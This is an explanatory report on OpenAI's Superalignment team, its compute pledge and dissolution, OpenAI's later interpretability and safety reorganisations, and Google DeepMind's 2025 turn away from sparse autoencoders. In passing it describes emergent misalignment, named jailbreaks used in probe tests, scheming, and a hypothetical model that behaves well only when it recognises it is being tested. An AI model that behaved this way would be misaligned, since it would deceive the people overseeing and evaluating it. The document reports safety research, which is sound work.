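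Leike had led OpenAI's previous alignment team, and most of its members joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He said on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### How the team ended

The team effectively lost one of its leaders after four months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever said he "deeply regretted" his part in the affair and left the board. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, an investigation for Fortune, reported that Sutskever never came back to work. According to some accounts, he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this.

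The team kept working and in December published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising machines smarter than themselves.

Sutskever's departure became public on May 14, 2024, when *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported it. Leike posted only "I resigned" on May 15, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He gave his reasons on May 17, when just over a fifth of the four years had passed. News outlets reported the team's dissolution the same day. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company.

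Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

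Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of the models then in development over theoretical work on controlling much later ones. Researchers could still use interpretability to test current models, but the emphasis moved away from the problem Superalignment was meant to solve.

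In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argued that the resignations more likely meant OpenAI had given up on preventing catastrophe than that the team had become unnecessary. If the team had become unnecessary, he argued, both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

Salib's explanation fits Leike's own account well. It fits Sutskever's case less well, because he had just lost a fight over who ran the company and so had another reason to leave. Sutskever wrote in his farewell post that he expected OpenAI's AGI to be "both safe and beneficial". Departing employees have reasons to be polite, so the post isn't strong evidence of what he believed. Still, of the two, only Leike publicly gave the reason Salib attributes to both.

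### Did the team get its compute?

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it did not receive the compute OpenAI had pledged. OpenAI gave each research team a regular allocation, which it reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra capacity, called "flex" compute, for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. The sources said that Superalignment's regular allocation was far below what the company had promised, and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests.

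According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have worked closely together, so their accounts may not be independent. But Leike had already complained publicly about compute. The sources also took a risk by speaking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never done so and that he had not known about the clause.

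Five of the six sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman in November, while the sixth said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true. If the shortage mainly followed the fight, the likely cause was losing Sutskever. The sources described him as the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for the team's share. If the shortage was already serious before then, even a founder's backing had not been enough.

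### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI worded the pledge in two slightly different ways on the same page. In the summary, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, which excludes whatever it bought later. The pledge's wording set no schedule for handing the compute over. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth.

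A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, where a unit is a fixed amount of processing. Suppose the whole company then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years, a total of 4,000.

| Reading of the pledge (illustrative) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four-year use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
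| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's use | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous, and is the hardest to reconcile with the words "to date". The other two are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what "compute" means. If it means an amount of processing, OpenAI could meet the pledge by providing 20 units once. If it means chips, a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 would produce 20 units every year for as long as they ran.

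Much of the public discussion omitted this distinction. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it paraphrased the announcement, and Salib wrote that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing resources to the team. Readers of either could easily have expected something like the 800 units.

In the first year, though, the two larger readings both come to 20 units. The team lasted only ten months, so the company's later growth does not explain the shortfall its members complained about. The pace of delivery might, because on the smallest reading the team would have been due only about 4 of the 20 units in that time.

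The sources' statement that the team never came close to 20% therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the company could still have meant to deliver most of the compute by July 2027. But the repeated refusals and the lack of a timetable are hard to reconcile with a serious plan to do so, and OpenAI had already closed the team it had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

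### Who was supposed to receive it?

In the summer of 2024, U.S. senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if it was not, what the real percentage was. OpenAI replied by letter that it was upholding the commitment and had always intended it for safety work across the company, not for one team. In an August 1 post reproduced by NDTV, Altman also described a commitment of at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

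The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute", and in the longer version of the pledge it dedicated the compute to a problem rather than a team. But that problem was aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described its work on making ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias as separate from, and in addition to, the new team's work.

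Counting all safety work would make the pledge much easier to meet. In the invented example, if ordinary product safety already used 15 units, OpenAI could reach 20 by adding only 5 for superintelligence. Altman's post also left out "secured to date". If his post is taken literally, Altman was promising a share of a much larger total to a much wider group. Outsiders had no figures to check either version.

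### What a checkable pledge would have specified

A checkable version of the pledge might have committed OpenAI to give the Superalignment team at least 1.25 units of compute every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, which adds up to the same 20 units. OpenAI would have had to define the unit as a number of hours on a particular type of chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. It would also have had to say which projects counted and who would get the remaining compute if it closed the team.

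Under such a schedule, the team would have been due 3.75 units by the end of March 2024. Leike could have compared that figure with his actual allocation, and his dispute with his managers would have been about a specific number.

Outsiders would have needed regular reports as well. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their total compute secret, but OpenAI could have let an auditor see the records and publish only whether it had delivered each quarter's amount. A fixed amount would still have become a shrinking share of the company's research. For safety work to grow along with its models, OpenAI would have had to promise a percentage of its current compute use, a far more expensive commitment.

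OpenAI has since published another 20% figure, unrelated to its 2023 pledge, which is easier to interpret because the company specified what it is a percentage of. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needed compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run trained models. If the monitored models used 50 units, monitoring would need about 10 more. Outsiders cannot verify this figure either.

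### The paper on GPT-4

On June 6, 2024, twenty days after news of the dissolution, OpenAI published the team's research on sparse autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) credited the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team". Sutskever and Leike were among the nine authors, although both had left. OpenAI announced the paper without mentioning Superalignment.

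The researchers took activations from a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and trained an SAE with 16 million features on them. For each set of activations *x*, the SAE scores every feature, keeps only the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from the few that remain:

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)),  *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of feature strengths and *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*. Training adjusts the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offset *b* to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Earlier SAEs kept the number of active features low by penalising their total strength, which also made the active ones too weak. Choosing *k* directly removed the need for the penalty.

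The researchers also reduced the number of "dead" features, which stop responding to any input during training and had been a problem in large SAEs. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their tests, but only 7% did in the largest SAE, leaving almost 15 million working features. Gao and colleagues noted that Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published shortly before, had trained 34 million features, of which 12 million worked. The two SAEs were trained on different models, and a larger count does not mean better explanations, but OpenAI's group was clearly working at a similar scale to Anthropic's when its parent team closed.

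The SAE fell far short of fully explaining GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported that when the model's activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. It added that many features remained hard to interpret. The same SAE would have scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which is more lenient because it compares the SAE with deleting the activations altogether. Deletion damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well.

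The paper also gives some idea of why the team wanted more compute. OpenAI thought that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, and one billion is about 62 times as many as the team had trained. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so a billion features would need about 15 times as much text. Processing each piece of text would also take about 62 times as much compute, so the whole training run would need roughly 900 times as much. This is a crude extrapolation, and the researchers expected the trend to break eventually, which would probably raise the compute needed further.

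Automated interpretability, the method named in the 2023 plan, also required a lot of compute. OpenAI's earlier scoring system could give high scores to explanations that were too broad. For example, one feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly. Catching such errors by having GPT-4 simulate the features took an enormous amount of compute, so the researchers used a cruder method that needed less. They did not link this choice to the refused requests. They still had enough compute to train their largest SAE on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

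### What became of the interpretability researchers

The paper lists Leo Gao as its primary contributor and Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu as its core research contributors. If all four were still on the team in May 2024, they made up about a sixth of the roughly 25 people OpenAI reassigned. The interpretability group may have been larger, because a paper doesn't have to credit everyone in the group.

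By late August, Wu had left. Fortune (2024) listed him and Steven Bills, who was named first on the 2023 research on explaining neurons, among eight people who had left OpenAI's safety research. William Saunders had resigned in February, before the team closed.

Dupré la Tour stayed at OpenAI, and Gao and Tillman were listed as OpenAI authors when the paper came out in June. Popular Science reported that other research groups had absorbed the team's members, while Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Neither report gave individual assignments, so it is unclear whether the interpretability researchers initially stayed together or spent some time apart.

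OpenAI planned to test whether the features in the GPT-4 paper could help to monitor and steer its frontier models. Its interpretability work continued, and Dan Mossing was leading it by the end of 2025.

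## What place has interpretability had at OpenAI since 2024?

OpenAI still had an interpretability team after it closed Superalignment, though it appears to have moved the team at least once. Job advertisements listed it under the Safety Systems department in 2025 or earlier, Research by June 2026 and Alignment by December 2026, though the last two may be the same place. In 2025 the team published research on the internals of GPT-4o, so it had access to a model in public use. OpenAI reorganised its other safety teams repeatedly in 2026, but none of those changes is reported to have affected interpretability staff.

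### The team's mission

In its job advertisements, OpenAI describes a team that studies representations, the patterns of activations in which a model encodes information. The team aims to use representations to explain how models behave and to build models whose representations are easier to understand.

OpenAI asks the team's researchers to aim for "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability". The "and/or" allows both pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, although Mossing, the team's leader, prefers simple, practical methods. OpenAI also expects the researchers to publish, build software for studying large models, and take on projects that it is unusually well placed to do.

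OpenAI had changed the job's title twice by September 2026, but the duties that Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed for it that month were nearly the same as in 2025.

### From Safety Systems to Alignment

Those changes in job title help date the team's moves. OpenAI was still advertising for a "Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability" in September 2025 but had shortened the title to "Researcher, Interpretability" by December. The copy on Refer Me that names Safety Systems has the older title, so it probably dates from 2025 or earlier, though the site still carried it in 2026. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability*, online by June 2026, lists the department as Research.

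| Job title | Title in use | Department shown | Pay range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability | September 2025 | Safety Systems | $310,000 to $460,000 |
| Researcher, Interpretability | December 2025 to June 2026 | Research | $310,000 to $460,000 |
| Researcher, Alignment Interpretability | September to December 2026 | Alignment | $295,000 to $500,000 |

If the labels are accurate, the team had left Safety Systems by June 2026, and perhaps by December 2025. It may not have moved again after that. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) appeared on an investment firm's job board in May under "Research", while OpenAI's own site lists the same job under "Alignment". Alignment may be part of Research, so both labels could be correct. There seems to be no public record of where the interpretability researchers worked within OpenAI in the months after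 Superalignment closed.

Leaving Safety Systems may have taken the team further from decisions about releases. Safety Systems had its own misalignment researchers, who attacked models to find out how safety measures fail, and OpenAI told applicants for those jobs that their findings would directly influence product launches. OpenAI made no such promise in its advertisements for interpretability jobs. But Safety Systems still wanted people with interpretability skills. OpenAI advertised for a researcher there to work on reducing frontier risks, and asked for someone willing to apply interpretability methods, among others.

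In September 2026, the midpoint of OpenAI's pay range for interpretability was $50,000 higher than for two neighbouring teams. The advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, on the team that studies how far people can rely on a model's chain of thought, offers $250,000 to $445,000, as does the oversight job. The gap could reflect competition for scarce skills or a difference in seniority as easily as the value OpenAI places on the work.

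### What the team published

The team's best-known work of 2025 was on emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can become malicious on unrelated subjects. To learn when and why this happens and how to prevent it, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with about 2 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the features' activity before and after the harmful training, steered the model with the features that had changed most, and had another model grade the answers. Several features seemed to represent misaligned personas. Strengthening them made a well-behaved model misbehave, and suppressing them made a misaligned model behave better.

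Tom Dupré la Tour then looked at the features whose activity had fallen. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), he reported that the feature with the largest drop was active on explanatory text and at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model he tested, and fewer than 1% of the answers became incoherent. Harmful training therefore seems to strengthen bad personas and weaken the model's default one, which gives developers two possible ways to repair the model.

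This method needs two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. It can also miss the real cause, because the features that change most need not be the ones that produce the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to find the responsible features in a single model. They sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

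*δ* = −(*g* · *d*)((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the model's activations at one point in the prompt, *ā* is their average over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The loss rises as the model finds an answer less likely, and *g* measures how the loss responds to small changes in the activations. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on a prompt, compared with an average of 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then *δ* is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad one's.

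The formula is an approximation, and it fails where the loss responds unevenly to changes in the activations. But it takes less computation than an exact answer, which would require running the model again for each of 2 million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried it on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, with 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 highest-scoring features included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 chosen by the older method. The same feature, associated with provocative, over-the-top language, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

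In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025) worked on the team's other aim, building models that are easier to understand. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others. They trained small models in which most connections had a strength of zero, then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task. This often left a circuit that a person could follow, with parts that matched recognisable concepts. But sparser models were less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, far fewer than commercial models have.

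*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continued research on these models by looking at single connections instead of whole circuits. It cites a critique from the same year, which argued that such circuits may be unfaithful, meaning that they may make sense to a person without matching how the full model does the task.

These publications are good evidence that OpenAI continued to staff the work. Dupré la Tour and Leo Gao, who had written the GPT-4 paper under Superalignment, were still publishing, and the attribution post credits "the Interpretability team." The evidence about access to models is more mixed. The researchers studied GPT-4o, a commercial model, but by December 2025 OpenAI had already released GPT-5. They used GPT-5 to grade answers and interpret features but published nothing about its internals. They may have studied newer models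 without being allowed to say so, or they may have used GPT-4o because they had already trained an SAE on it.

The team seems to have published nothing comparable in 2026. In November, the front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* showed an essay by Jakub Pachocki on keeping increasingly capable AI aligned, and LASER, a method for finding the conversations most worth checking when evaluating a model's safety. LASER uses simple classifiers, as linear probing does, but to select test data rather than to explain a model. Publishing less doesn't prove that the team had shrunk, since its researchers may have been busy with internal problems, especially after the Hugging Face attack in July.

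### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI first disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 according to Gizmodo. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had created Mission Alignment in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, whereas Superalignment did technical research, so Gizmodo's suggestion that the team was Superalignment's successor is misleading. Neither report identifies any of the seven as an interpretability researcher.

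A larger change followed in July, when chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had headed Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. If the interpretability team was in Safety Systems in 2025, Heidecke presumably oversaw it then.

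The advertisement under "Research" was online a month before the merger, so the merger does not explain why the team left that department. It may still have changed who was above the team, but it is unclear whether Alignment also reports to Glaese. Safety Systems still existed after the merger, and OpenAI listed at least 14 open jobs there in December.

OpenAI disputes reports that it disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Other outlets repeated the claim, including Engadget, where *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the change as part of a restructuring. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update added the next day to *OpenAI split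 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026).

The two sides mostly agree on the arrangement but disagree about what to call it. OpenAI said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin objected that no single team was now looking at all the risks together. OpenAI's December job list still had one opening in a department called Preparedness, which fits its denial, though a company can keep a team's name after dissolving the team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and neither Constantin nor Dent mentions interpretability staff.

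### Has safety lost its independence?

Critics see these changes as part of a longer decline. Gizmodo's list of people who left after Jan Leike includes Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness and left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year later. According to Stan, July was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Critics worry that an executive responsible for both building and checking models can settle conflicts between the two in private, and may favour building.

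A list of departures is weak evidence for this. OpenAI grew quickly over the same period, people leave for many reasons, and the list does not compare departures among safety leaders with those among leaders elsewhere in the company. Heidecke left at the time of the merger, but that doesn't prove he objected to it.

The critics gained stronger evidence in October, when OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They had worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, evaluations and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and none of them describes working on interpretability. They have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal, and they acknowledge that other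 versions of events are circulating.

Their letter also partly contradicts the critics' account. They wrote that until the week they were fired, about three months after the merger, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If they are right, putting safety under a research executive did not by itself silence people.

OpenAI presents safety as part of developing models. Its main example comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published ten days after news of the merger. During limited internal use, a model designed for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and let some staff use the model again. The Alignment department also runs chain-of-thought monitoring on the company's largest training runs.

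There is a good case for integrating interpretability research. Researchers need a model's activations to study it, and their findings change nothing unless the people training the model act on them. A separate department could struggle to get the activations and to have its findings used. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public pledge of compute, but its members still said they didn't get enough compute. However, OpenAI chose its own example, and pausing a model used by a limited number of employees is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

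A record of disagreements would be the most useful evidence of whether safety at OpenAI is built into development or has lost its independence. Suppose interpretability researchers found, a week before a release, that a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. If safety were built into development, the researchers would have had access to the model during training, and their finding could delay the release. If safety had lost its independence, Glaese or another executive could release the model anyway, and the researchers would have nobody else to appeal to. The record would need to show how often such conflicts arose, who made the final decision, and whether the researchers could take their case to the company's Safety and Security Committee.

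Figures from before and after July would help too. The critics' reading would be more credible if the interpretability team lost compute or people to product work after the merger, or if safety staff began leaving at a much higher rate than other researchers. Evidence for OpenAI's reading would be that the team got earlier access to new models and that the people training them changed their plans because of its findings. Outsiders can observe publication more easily. An unflattering paper on the internals of a current model would be good evidence that the team could still speak freely, and would also resolve the question of access that its work on GPT-4o left open.

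## Why did Google DeepMind's team turn away from sparse autoencoders in 2025?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in March 2025, mainly because simpler methods repeatedly outperformed them on practical tasks. In the team's own experiment, a linear probe recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, and probes built on SAE features did not match it. By December the team was judging every method by whether it helped with a measurable task. It still used SAEs and released a large new set of them that month. Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether the team's staff or compute changed.

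### Measuring progress in 2024

In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team's main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs. Much of the work consisted of small technical variations. For example, the researchers tried Anthropic's latest technique for reducing the number of dead features, found that it did worse than their existing method, and adjusted it until it did about as well.

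The team struggled to tell whether such changes mattered. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against one. The team tried training SAEs on small artificial networks that carry out known programs, but ran into various difficulties. It mostly relied on two measurements: how accurately an SAE rebuilt a model's activations, and how few features it needed to do so.

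The team could improve these numbers but did not know how much the improvements mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one, and the team did not know how much error it could tolerate or what it could do with an SAE that had a given error. In his talk on the change of direction, Nanda said, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024."

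One of the team's later refinements had the same problem. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2025) described SAE features that were active on more than about a tenth of all tokens and often seemed uninterpretable. The standard training penalty depends only on how often features are active on average, so it tolerates a few very busy features if the others are quiet enough. The researchers added a squared term. If feature *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of tokens, the new penalty is proportional to

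Σ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ²/*p*₀)

where *p*₀ sets the frequency at which the squared term begins to dominate. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. The standard penalty is the same as it would be if one were active on 19% and the other on 1%, because both pairs add up to 0.2. With *p*₀ at 0.1, the new penalty is 0.40 for the even pair and about 0.56 for the uneven one, so training discourages the busy feature.

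The new penalty removed most of the busy features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the researchers were unsure whether it had produced better SAEs. A plain average of the features' interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, while an average that gave busier features more weight tended to be better with the new penalty.

### The test on harmful requests

The team therefore looked for a task that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, that mattered to other people, and where SAEs might have an advantage. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

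The team chose to detect prompts in which the user wants to do harm. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a successful jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

A linear probe can put weight on every activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few meaningful SAE features to be less prone to this. It might do slightly worse on familiar prompts but should do better on unfamiliar ones. They tested this by changing both the prompts and the tricks between training and the final test.

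| | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a machine-generated string of text | Two others, "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Instructions that make a harmful text innocuous | Count its words; ignore one instruction | Put it in capitals; find synonyms |
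| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The innocuous instructions made the task harder because a question about how many words a dangerous request contains looks harmful but isn't. When jailbreaks varied in strength, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training data.

The team recorded activations at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained linear probes on the raw activations and compared them with probes on a single SAE feature and on groups of 2 to 50 features. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

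The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature did worse, including on the shifted data. Probes with five or more SAE features generally scored slightly below the linear probe. They were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

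### Trying to repair the autoencoders

The SAEs might have failed because the team had trained them on the wrong text. They came from Gemma Scope, the team's earlier public release. The team had trained the chat version on activations from the chat model as it read pretraining text formatted as user prompts, rather than real conversations, so the SAEs could easily have missed concepts that matter mostly in chat.

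The researchers trained new SAEs on real chat responses and also continued training the old ones on them. Both approaches improved the results by about the same amount. The best single feature now came close to the linear probe in some cases, but the SAEs still did not match it.

The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstruction reduced performance by less than 0.003 on familiar data. On the shifted data, it reduced performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 after the chat training. If those losses are on the same scale as the scores above, a probe that ranked about 1 pair in 1,000 wrongly on the original activations would rank about 1 in 20 wrongly on the original SAE's reconstruction. The SAE was therefore discarding information that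 the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, and the chat training recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data, a benefit the comparison could not measure. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmless set included questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe benefited from the cleaning too, so the result somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. But Smith and colleagues noted that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the text on which a linear probe was most active, so the team might have found these flaws without SAEs.

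### What the researchers concluded

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it would not have justified a change of direction by itself. Other groups had also reported poor results. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared probes on a wide range of datasets and found that those using SAEs rarely performed best, except when many labels were wrong or perhaps when data were scarce. Separate studies had found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAEs did.

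Some evidence favored SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology, because they could pick out each feature's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. Doing this made little difference in the harmful-intent experiment, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later acknowledged that SAEs also seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, although they made worse ones when the data were only in English.

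The team based its decision on the overall pattern of results, arguing that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks at which they beat simpler methods. The researchers concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They planned to study how models differ from one another, models trained to be deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. They did not rule out returning to SAEs and encouraged others to work on the method's underlying flaws instead of improving reconstruction scores.

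### Was it a test of SAEs at all?

Sam Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden defect, objected to this reading when the post came out, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not have won. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. For example, harmful intent might be a blend of dozens of concepts, such as weapons, fraud and threats. A probe limited to five features would then miss some of them, even if each feature were flawless.

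He also thought the result counted against interpretability in general. In his view, a linear probe used only as a classifier is ordinary machine learning, since nobody tries to understand the direction it finds. If such a probe solves a problem, solving it doesn't require an SAE or any other interpretability method.

Nanda replied that the experiment was only one factor in his decision. He also cited failures on several other tasks, known defects in SAEs, and the narrowness of their few successes. He argued that if people justified SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs ought to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but such a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

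Marks seems right about the comparison between sparse and linear probes. The team conceded in the post that it had become "a lot more confused" about whether an ideal SAE should win. But his objection does not apply to the reconstruction test, which used linear probes in both conditions. The only difference was whether the activations had passed through an SAE, and the probe did worse when they had.

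Marks also proposed a better use for interpretability: removing an unwanted influence from a model when no data isolate it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies may learn to rely on gender. With a method Marks had helped develop, a researcher could look through the classifier's SAE features and switch off the ones about gender, without a dataset labelled for gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought. A commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

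Another participant, writing for the team's side, described SAEs as closer to a clustering algorithm than to a way of finding the "true" directions in a model. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way. He accepted that people who had hoped SAEs would lead to an exhaustive and accurate account of a model had reason to be disappointed. Google DeepMind's team had shared that hope. It later wrote that it had taken up SAEs as a possible way to get an interpretable version of any activation.

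### From one method to a way of choosing problems

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of approach. It had previously used models' internals to explain their behaviour. It now also wanted to include work that used internals without explaining behaviour, such as probes that block misuse, and work that explained behaviour without using internals, such as reading a model's chain of thought.

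That leaves many possible projects, so the team needed a way to choose. In his talk, Nanda described how it narrows them down. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps the problems that seem essential. Of these, it keeps the ones where interpretability researchers can contribute more than other safety researchers. Finally, it keeps the ones it can test on today's models.

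The Google DeepMind team thinks its advantages are experience in manipulating activations, patience in finding out why a model did something, and tools for finding explanations nobody had thought of. It does not list proving that a model is safe among these advantages. In a companion post, the team described interpretability as good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore prefers questions about single incidents, such as whether a model that put a security flaw into important code was scheming or confused.

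CAFT, a project the team supervised, shows how a proxy task works. A future model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them, and developers may not be able to remove every hint from the data. The goal is therefore to control what a model learns even when an unwanted cue is always present.

Nobody can yet test this on the future model, so the researchers, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, chose a version they could test. They would fine-tune a current model, or train it further on selected examples, with a misleading cue in every example. They had to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. For example, if the correct answer to every training question is option A, a model that learns to answer correctly gets the same training score as one that learns to choose A. The difference shows only on new questions with other answers.

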